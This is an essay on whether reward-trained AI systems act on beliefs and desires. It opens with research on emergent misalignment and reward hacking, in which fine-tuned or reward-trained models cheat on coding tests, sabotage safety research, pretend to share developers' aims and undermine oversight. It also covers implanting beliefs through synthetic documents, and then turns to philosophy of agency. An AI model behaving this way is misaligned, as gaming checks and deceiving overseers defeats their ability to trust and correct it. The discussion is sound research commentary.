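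Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before the bad training begins. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as careful. The difference in the model's activity showed how it represented the two kinds of speaker. The differences for four unrelated subjects overlapped far more than chance would predict. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on examples of bad advice while removing this shared part of its activity throughout. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, whereas removing a random part of the same size left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Adding the shared part to the original model produced up to 45.4 per cent misaligned answers.

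But Nadaf may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was supposed to be learning. When Nadaf removed the same part after training instead, only about a third of the misalignment went away. Nadaf also did not reproduce the result of Betley's control in this 14-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on insecure code led to 1.8 to 5.2 per cent misaligned answers, while the same code presented as educational led to 4.5 to 8 per cent.

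*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. But Betley and colleagues found the effect in a model that had only been pretrained, and Wang and colleagues found it in models without safety training. Erosion may still contribute in ordinary assistants, but it can't be the whole cause.

A persona feature is a single inner state with many effects, including some that nobody trained. But it doesn't seem to lead to opposite actions depending on what the agent wants, as the woman's belief about beer does. It works more like a bad temper, which pushes most of what a person does in the same direction. Its wide influence is therefore weaker evidence about the wiring problem than it first appears.

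### What else changes when a model learns to cheat?

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the task, for example by making a program pass its tests even though it doesn't work. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models became misaligned on tasks unrelated to coding after learning to cheat on Anthropic's own coding tasks, as summarised by Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models had learned about the possible cheats from documents or from hints in their instructions, and reward then strengthened the cheating.

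*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) explains that the misbehaviour included sabotaging safety research and pretending to share the developers' aims. It also describes a remedy, inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions say that cheating is acceptable. Anthropic's models still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour mostly did not appear.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave the model 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating, and hinted at how to cheat. They measured misalignment in conversations and in invented office situations, such as one where the model could frame a colleague. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in training runs where it never learned to. With the inoculating instruction, cheating models scored about the same on misalignment as models that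 had never learned to cheat.

Other attempts have had less clear results. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained open models to cheat reliably but found misalignment only in some models and runs. Jose and Stastny report that the institute's team found no measurable benefit from inoculation. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but it scored zero on their main test of misalignment.

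The clearest negative result comes from Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They rewarded two large models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on a wide range of coding tasks with loopholes, and never told them that the loopholes existed. Both models learned to cheat and also cheated more on new tasks, including a chess test, but they often missed loopholes that seemed obvious to the researchers. The models showed almost no sign of wider misalignment on tests of character or on the kinds of tests that Anthropic had used. The researchers also tried instructions calling cheating terrible and evil, hoping that a model that cheated anyway would become worse in other ways, but this did not happen.

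Yudelson and Ivanov think their models mostly learned a collection of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. Both models did become broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning like Betley's, so they were capable of it. One possible explanation is that documents or hints about cheating lead a model to treat all cheating as one trait, which it already associates with malice. Another, suggested by a reader of their post, is that recent pretraining text contains many stories about coding assistants that cheat without being evil, so reward could strengthen that character instead. Neither explanation has much direct evidence. Another reader says several groups tried and failed to produce the effect with reward before Anthropic's study but never published their results. If that is right, the published record makes the effect look more dependable than it is.

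### Knowledge that doesn't spread

Language models also fail to make connections that a person would make at once. Someone who learns that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film can normally say who directed it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes their test. They fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, always with the name before the description or always after it. When they reversed the order in the test, the models were no more likely to give the correct name than a random one. This shows that a network can store a fact in a way that serves one use and not another, but because the training was supervised, it doesn't show a limit of learning from reward.

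The failure depends a good deal on how the model learns. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama, which scored zero on one reversal task, with GLM, which has a different training objective and scored about 80 per cent. A modified training method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that the problem persists even after training on trillions of words and word fragments, because most facts are rare. They greatly reduced it by also training models on reversed text in which names stayed intact. Researchers were still studying the problem in 2026, for example in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. So the curse is not a fixed limit on neural networks, but removing it has taken training designed for the purpose.

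A more demanding test is to give a model a new belief and see how much of its behaviour changes. Researchers do this with synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict thousands of invented articles and textbook passages that all take some claim for granted. According to Jose and Stastny's summary, *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that implanted claims affected the models' answers in related contexts and persisted despite attempts to argue the models out of them. It also found that the models' internal patterns for these claims often resembled those for real knowledge.

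These findings suggest that training can connect a new claim to much that a model already knows. However, *Believe It or Not* also reports that how credible the documents seemed made little difference, while consistency and direct repetition mattered more. People who notice that a claim comes from an unreliable source will often discount it, but the model's knowledge about sources seems to have had little influence on what it learned.

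Training a model on a claim can also have different effects from stating the claim in its instructions. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact, with a model that had learned to treat facts in its instructions as true. Telling that model a false fact worked better than telling an ordinary model, but it gave in more easily than the 25 models when a user kept objecting.

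Jose and Stastny found the opposite advantage in a different test. They fine-tuned Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find faults. Afterwards, the model approved of reward hacking when asked, applied the idea to related tasks, defended it in debate and rated its own cheating more favourably. If the model had fully absorbed the claim, learning to cheat should have been as harmless as it was with the inoculating instruction.

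Instead, the model became more misaligned than one that had never seen the documents. Its combined misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for the other model. If the documents had no effect, the model that had seen them would get the four highest scores about once in 126 times, which gives the researchers' p-value of 0.008. The documents had already raised misalignment on one test before any reward, but the difference remained when Jose and Stastny left that test out.

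They suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and misalignment, even though their content should have weakened it. Whatever the cause, the implanted claim affected what the model said about cheating but did not have the expected effect on what it later learned. With only the interviews and debates, an experimenter would have overestimated how widely the claim affected the model.

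### Did pretraining build the links?

In the studies of cheating and bad advice, rewarding a narrow behaviour seems to change many others, but pretraining may already have connected these behaviours. Ordinary writing contains many characters who give reckless advice and also boast, threaten and lie. A model that learns to predict such writing may acquire a concept of a malicious character, linked to many things such a character would say or do. Rewarding bad advice about cars would then only have to make that concept more active, not create its links to other behaviours.

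Wang and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, and the small amount of information in a reward supports it. If a grader marks 6,000 answers right or wrong, the marks contain at most 6,000 bits, about enough to store 750 letters of plain text. That is far too little to specify how a villain would answer questions about marriage, boredom and world government, but it could easily be enough to select one of the model's existing characters.

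Nadaf's experiment is also evidence for selection, since the structure that carried the misalignment existed before the bad training. But the model had already been through assistant training, so the structure may not have come from pretraining. *Countdown-Code* (2026) observes that large studies of reward hacking leave open whether the cheating comes purely from reward or already exists in some form after the earlier training stages.

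The best evidence comes from a second experiment by Jose and Stastny. They trained a model on invented documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical views, a connection the model had no reason to have made before. They then rewarded the model for cheating, and it expressed those views. The model had learned the link by predicting text, and rewarding the cheating brought out the views. The earlier failure with the inoculating documents also fits this explanation, if the link those documents taught was weaker than the model's old association between cheating and malice.

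Like recruitment, this sort of selection involves reward acting on a state that already exists. But the rat's state had no earlier connection to pressing, while the model's concept of a malicious character was probably already connected to thousands of kinds of answer. Reward therefore explains how the rat's state became linked to pressing, but it may explain only why the model's concept is active so much of the time.

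This is something like a real example of Richardson's "standby" function, which a state has before it controls any behaviour. If the toxic persona came to indicate malicious speakers during pretraining, that history helps explain why rewarding bad car advice leads to threats. If most of the bad advice in the pretraining text had come from comedians, the same reward might have led to jokes. Hofmann and Schulte could answer, as in the rat's case, that the features had these links only because certain words occurred together in the text.

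Evidence from language models helps much less with the causal question. These models learn to predict text written by people whose beliefs could already guide many kinds of action. A model can pick up the results of that ability from their writing, including stories in which somebody hides a key to keep a housemate away from the beer. That may explain how a language model comes to connect beliefs with actions, but it can't explain how people first became able to do so.

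### An experiment that could separate them

To find out whether reward builds links between behaviours or selects among existing ones, experimenters would need to control the pretraining. They could train two small language models from scratch on collections of text that differ only in whether the characters who give bad car advice are cruel or unusually generous. They would then reward both models for giving bad car advice. If pretraining supplies the links, the model trained on cruel characters should become crueller and the other more generous. If the reward itself creates them, both models should change in the same way.

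Researchers would also need models that got the same text without reward, and models that were rewarded the same number of times for good advice. Otherwise a change might come from the text alone, or from the disruption caused by any further training. Looking for the relevant features before and after each stage would show when they formed, and altering them would show whether the behaviour depends on them.

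An experiment of that kind could show that reward selects among abilities the system already has from pretraining. A better test of whether reward can also build new ones would start without pretraining, as with the Sokoban player, and vary the goals. Suppose an agent learns by reward to fetch drinks from a locked box and to hide toys from a rival, but never gets a chance to hide a drink. The experimenters then give it the goal of keeping a drink from the rival. To rule out luck, they would need many such combinations, including some where the right action is the opposite of the one rewarded before.

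If the agent succeeds, researchers could alter the inner state that carries the information that the box contains a drink. The change should stop the agent from going to the box when its goal is to fetch a drink, and from protecting the box when its goal is to keep the drink from the rival. If only the fetching changes, the agent probably has separate records for the two tasks, as we would expect from Nayebi's result about separate blocks of tasks. A second group of agents could have the same experiences, but with rewards that don't depend on what they do. If those agents did just as well once given the new goal, their success would be mostly due to learning to predict the environment, as seems to have been the case for Tolman and Honzik's unfed rats.

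## Do reward-trained AI systems act on beliefs and desires of their own?

Suppose experimenters found an agent in which altering one inner state changed both how it fetched drinks and how it guarded them. They could still ask whether that state was the agent's own belief or just a useful part, like the metal strip in a thermostat. Dretske doubted for years that machines could have beliefs. In 1985 he wrote that even the most sophisticated computers lack something essential to membership in "the society of rational agents". On the theory he later developed, they lack the right kind of history.

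### Coins, plants and learned control

Dretske (1998), in *Minds, machines, and money*, compares a common picture of the mind to a vending machine. A coin's size, shape and density make the machine release a can, while its monetary value has no effect on the mechanism. If beliefs work like coins, a belief moves a person's arm through its neural properties, and what the belief is about makes no difference.

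The value of money indirectly helps to explain vending machines. The manufacturer built the machine to accept discs of that size because coins of that size are worth money. Their value is a structuring cause, but only through what the manufacturer knew and wanted. The thermostat's wiring likewise depends on the engineer's beliefs.

In *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999), Dretske argues that an agent's thoughts must explain what it does. According to Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), one of Dretske's examples is the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. The plant must have some inner state that correlates with the season and causes the change. But the plant didn't learn to change colour, so on Dretske's view it isn't an agent.

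The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that evolution or a designer could make the same connection, so it isn't clear why learning must make it. Butlin replies that thermostats and plants would then count as agents, but he finds this reply unsatisfying on its own. He adds that an agent may need some independence from the information that went into its original form.

Dretske's essay *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works* suggests another reason. In a passage quoted in the course notes *Robot Intentionality III*, he says that a recipe for thought can't list anybody's thoughts as ingredients, just as a recipe for candy can't list candy. An engineer who connects a state to a movement because of what she knows about the state has put her own thoughts into the recipe. When an animal learns, the state gets connected to the movement because of the state's own connection with the world.

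A network trained by reward seems to pass this test. Programmers choose its layout, its learning rule and its reward, but not the strengths of its connections. Nobody decided which numbers in the Sokoban player would represent a box's route, and researchers had to search for them afterwards. The programmers chose to reward solved puzzles, but an experimenter also chooses to feed the rat for pressing the bar.

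Butlin reports that Dretske (1993) reached a different conclusion in *Can intelligence be artificial?*, arguing that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because genuine intelligence has to come from learning and nothing that comes from learning is artificial. Butlin finds this surprising, since *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in artificial neural networks. The argument may still allow for intelligent machines. If a machine learned in the right way, Dretske could accept that it was intelligent and deny only that its intelligence was artificial.

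*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply published in the same journal issue, distinguishes between a machine acquiring a new state that represents something and an existing state coming to represent something. Engineers could therefore install states that are "destined" to acquire particular meanings. For example, an engineer might build a robot with a light sensor and a learning rule that, in any ordinary room, will eventually give the sensor control of the arm. She could predict what the sensor's state would come to represent, but it would not represent that until the robot had interacted with the room.

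The issue matters in practice because developers often train a network once and then copy its connection strengths to many computers. A copy has learned nothing itself, so on a strict reading of Dretske it has no beliefs. But its connection strengths result from what the original network's states indicated during training, and whoever copied it need not have known what those states indicated. The copy is therefore quite unlike a thermostat, and it would be odd to say that only the original had beliefs.

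Dretske defines a pure desire for something as a tendency for getting it to strengthen an agent's links. Programmers install this tendency in an artificial agent, but it could still be a desire, since evolution presumably gave rats their taste for food. When developers stop the training and put the system to use, though, nothing strengthens its links any more. By Dretske's definition it has then lost its pure desires, even though its behaviour may be just as it was the day before. The reward theory of desire faces the same difficulty. If a rat lost the ability to learn but still pressed the bar when hungry, we would naturally say that it still wanted food. The strengthening of links may therefore be better as evidence of how a desire shapes learning than as a definition of desire.

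### Acting for what comes next

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions for agency are too easy to meet. His example is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. In supervised training, the network assigns a probability to each category, and the learning rule adjusts the connections according to how the result differs from the correct label. A pattern of activity that correlates with pictures of pandas comes to cause the answer "panda", partly because of that correlation. This is recruitment, so Dretske's account implies that AlexNet acts on a belief about a panda. Butlin objects that AlexNet has a function, as a heart does, but does not pursue a goal.

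He argues that reinforcement learning provides what AlexNet lacks. AlexNet's answer doesn't affect which picture comes next, and its feedback gives the correct answer for each picture separately. A reinforcement learner's feedback is only the reward it has received and the situation it is now in, which its own action helped to bring about. It can therefore learn to take an action because of what that action makes possible later. Julia Haas, a philosopher at DeepMind, gives the example of making coffee. Even if only drinking the coffee is rewarding, grinding the beans has a high expected value because it is a step towards drinking it.

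On Butlin's "instrumental view", something is an agent if and only if two conditions hold:

1. It has gone through a process, at least partly one of learning, that makes it give certain outputs in response to certain inputs.
2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. In other words, information about how outputs affect later inputs influences the process, and the process functions to promote a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction.

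His verdicts on particular systems show what the definition includes:

| System | Agent? | Butlin's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Network that learns Atari games by Q-learning | Yes | Credit for points passes back to the earlier moves that led to them |
| The same network after its training has ended | Yes | Past learning still explains its moves |
| Planner with a model supplied by a programmer | No | It hasn't learned |
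| Program that learns which of several slot machines pays best | No | Its choices don't change the situation it faces next |
| Network that learns by supervised training to copy an agent's moves | No | Its own learning isn't sensitive to what the moves lead to |

The copying network is the most debatable case, because it could behave exactly like an agent in every situation. Butlin holds that the outcomes of the moves explain the copy's behaviour only through the origin of its training data. He similarly accepts that if a perfect replica of a living human formed by chance in a swamp, it would not be an agent at first, because it would have no history of learning.

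In pretraining, language models learn to reproduce what people have written. Butlin argued in 2022 that models such as GPT-3 were not agents after pretraining alone, because their predictions during pretraining had no effect on the text they saw next. When such a model writes a paragraph, each word it produces becomes part of its input, but it hasn't learned to choose a word for the sake of what it can write afterwards. To learn this, it would need training in which its outputs affected its inputs, and some way of evaluating whole sequences. Developers now use reward to train many language models on long tasks, such as writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. By Butlin's test, those models should count as agents, at least in the behaviour that this training shaped.

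To be an agent in Butlin's sense, a system needs more than one trained link, but not much more. Suppose a simulated rat's trial ends as soon as pressing a bar brings food, and its presses have no effect on when the light next comes on. Like the slot-machine program, this rat isn't an agent. If we add a chain that turns on the light, and the rat learns by Q-learning to pull the chain and then press the bar, it qualifies, because it now pulls the chain because of what this leads to. But it still can't use what it knows for anything it hasn't tried. Butlin's account of what makes behaviour purposeful is reasonable, but an agent that meets his conditions might still be unable to hide a key.

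### What the algorithms represent

Agents that all meet Butlin's conditions can store very different information. In Monte Carlo control, the agent follows one policy many times and records the total reward that came after each action in each situation. Suppose pulling the chain in the dark led to totals of 4, 0 and 5 on three occasions. The agent would give that action a value of 3, the average, and then change its policy to favour actions with higher values. This record does not include the fact that the chain turned on a light.

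R-Max, a model-based algorithm, keeps one table of the situation to expect after each action and another of the reward to expect in each situation. The agent works out every possible sequence of actions a certain number of steps ahead and starts on the best one. If food loses its value, changing one entry in the reward table can change the agent's whole plan. The entry recording that the chain turns on the light stays the same, so the agent can still use it for other purposes.

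The R-Max entries therefore look more like separate beliefs and desires. A value of 3 for pulling the chain combines the two, because it depends on both what pulling it leads to and how rewarding that is. Like Thorndike's links, such a value can guide good behaviour without recording why the behaviour is good.

However, R-Max does less well by Dretske's standard, since its programmer decided which situation each row of the table stands for. Haas quotes a definition of deep reinforcement learning in which the neural network's representations are learned "rather than stipulated by a designer". But a network that learns its own representations isn't necessarily flexible. The Atari network in Butlin's example trained on each game separately and lost its ability to play one game when it trained on another. A system can therefore have reusable knowledge without learning its own representations,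 or the reverse.

### What makes a state a goal?

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) ask for more flexibility than Butlin does. They describe goals as representations that guide behaviour rationally and combine systematically with other representations. They think these two properties underlie most formal accounts of goals, though they don't offer them as a strict definition. They use "desire" for a state that may not affect behaviour at all, so their "goal" is closer to what Dretske and his critics mean by a desire that guides action.

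Abel and Ho give the example of a woman who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury, so she lengthens her practice runs gradually. If she then learns that stretching prevents injuries, she adds stretching to her routine. They call this ability to combine goals with knowledge "perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behavior". A single trained link wouldn't be enough, because new knowledge about stretching would have nothing to combine with.

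They also show why an agent can't simply combine the behaviours it has learned for separate goals. Suppose a rat knows the best route to a large cheese via a small blue cheese, and the best route via a small pink one. Averaging the two routes might send it straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. To collect all three, the rat has to combine the goals and then work out a new route. The same difficulty arose for Dretske's reply to Melnyk, where two trained links competed instead of producing a new action.

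Abel and Ho apply the distinction between syntax and semantics in language to reinforcement learning. They treat the reward numbers as syntax, like the words and grammar of a sentence, and a preference among policies as the meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but leaves the same policies best, so the goal is the same, much as an active and a passive sentence can describe the same event.

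Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that simple rewards can't express some preferences. Suppose an agent moves back and forth between two rooms, turning left or right in each, and we want it to turn the same way in both. If we reward each turn separately, left-left scores better than left-right only if a left turn in the second room gets more reward than a right turn. But right-right scores better than right-left only if a right turn there gets more reward than a left turn. Both can't be true, so the reward would have to depend on the two turns together.

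This account explains what a reward function means, but the trained agent may have a different goal. Haas notes that in machine learning, researchers design the reward to communicate what they want the agent to achieve. The CoinRun agent's programmers wanted it to reach the coin and rewarded it for doing so, but it learned to run to the end of the level.

### Do language models represent the world?

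Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They divide the question in two: whether the models have inner representations of the world, and whether they have robust dispositions to act. On representation, they consider five conditions taken from rival theories and argue that language models meet all of them:

- Inner states carry information about the world.
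- These states affect what the system does.
- The system reasons with them roughly as people reason.
- Relations among the states mirror relations among the things they represent.
- A process like natural selection produced them.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without any description of the board or the rules. Researchers trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. But the probes might have computed the board from a record of the moves in that activity, so the researchers altered the activity that the probes had read, as if a piece had changed colour. The network's predictions changed to match the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced it.

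Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training preserves connection strengths that reduce prediction errors, much as natural selection preserves useful traits. Unlike mutation, training doesn't make changes at random, but they don't think this affects whether the results have functions. Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" reply that the models learned only to predict words. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world may be a means of predicting words about it. That seems right for Othello-GPT, but it brings back Stich's problem about the light and the food. The function of the same state might be to indicate either where the pieces are or which moves are likely to come next.

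These conditions differ in how much flexibility they require. A state could carry information without guiding any behaviour, and a single effect could be enough to show that it is causally effective. The condition on structure involves many related states. In one experiment, researchers showed GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1, with examples of how to name its position. After seeing only northerly or easterly positions, the model could name southerly and westerly ones. The model went beyond its examples, but only in naming directions.

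Goldstein and Levinstein think a model needs both representations and stable dispositions to act to have beliefs and desires. The best explanation of what it writes must be that it is pursuing goals. They find some evidence of such dispositions in how language models play games, but consider it inconclusive. They are therefore much more confident that language models represent the world than that these models have beliefs or desires.

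### Could many separate rules do the same?

A sceptic can accept that a model behaves flexibly and still deny that it has beliefs. Perhaps the model has memorised a great many answers and learned thousands of shallow rules for extending them to similar questions. Each rule would be like one of the rat's links, and the model would look flexible because it had so many rules.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply by citing a study of a network that learned modular addition, the kind of sum we do on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. A learner that had memorised 100 of the 144 such sums on a twelve-hour clock would have to guess the other 44. Early in training, the network behaved like this, answering the sums it had trained on perfectly and new ones poorly. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it answered the new sums accurately too. Researchers found that,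 internally, the network placed numbers around a circle and added them by moving round it.

Othello-GPT provides similar evidence. Othello has four possible opening moves, and researchers picked one and left every game that began with it out of the training data. The network did equally well on the missing games.

These results refute the claim that neural networks only memorise, but each shows a general method within one narrow task. The sceptic could say that a language model has many such methods with little to connect them, and some evidence supports this. Goldstein and Levinstein cite work by Vafa and colleagues, who found that models could do well on existing tests even though their inner models of games, routes and puzzles varied in coherence. Language models also show the reversal curse, in which a model can use a fact in one direction but fail to use it in the other.

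But whether the rules share information matters more than how many there are. Suppose a household robot has a thousand separate rules for fetching, guarding, buying and talking about drinks, and they all use one record of whether there is beer in the fridge. Changing that record would change the robot's behaviour in all these ways, and a new rule could use the record at once. We could reasonably call the record a belief, however crude the rules were. If each rule had its own record instead, the robot could buy more beer while telling a guest that the fridge was full of it. The sceptic may therefore be right about only some of a model's abilities.

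### Agency, moral status and consciousness

Butlin is looking for the most basic difference between agents and other things. He says that agents need not make plans, feel emotions or reflect on their motives, and his account counts a network that plays Atari games as an agent. If agency alone gave something moral status, meaning that its interests mattered for its own sake, then we might wrong such a network by making it lose. That is hard to believe, and nothing in Butlin's conditions for agency supports it.

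Desire has a closer connection with moral status. Goldstein and Levinstein note that, on one important view, a being can be harmed if its desires can go unsatisfied, though more may be necessary, such as consciousness. They leave open whether language models have desires, so their argument wouldn't support the conclusion that the models can be harmed, and they don't draw it.

The view would also make the definition of desire matter in practice. If Dretske's definition is right, a developer who ends a network's training also ends its pure desires, so nothing that happens afterwards could frustrate them. If a desire is instead a state that combines with knowledge to guide action, as Abel and Ho's account of goals suggests, the network could keep its desires as long as it was running.

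Consciousness, in the sense of there being something it is like to be the system, is also a separate question. A patient who is awake but paralysed may be in pain and unable to act on it, while the Atari network acts without giving us any evidence that it feels anything. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss one possible connection between representation and experience. The philosopher David Rosenthal associates colour experiences with a network of similarities, in which red is closer to orange than to yellow. Experiments suggest that language models represent colours in a similar arrangement, so Goldstein and Levinstein think the models may meet this condition. But a paint manufacturer's database could arrange its colours in the same way, and we wouldn't take that as evidence that it experiences colour.
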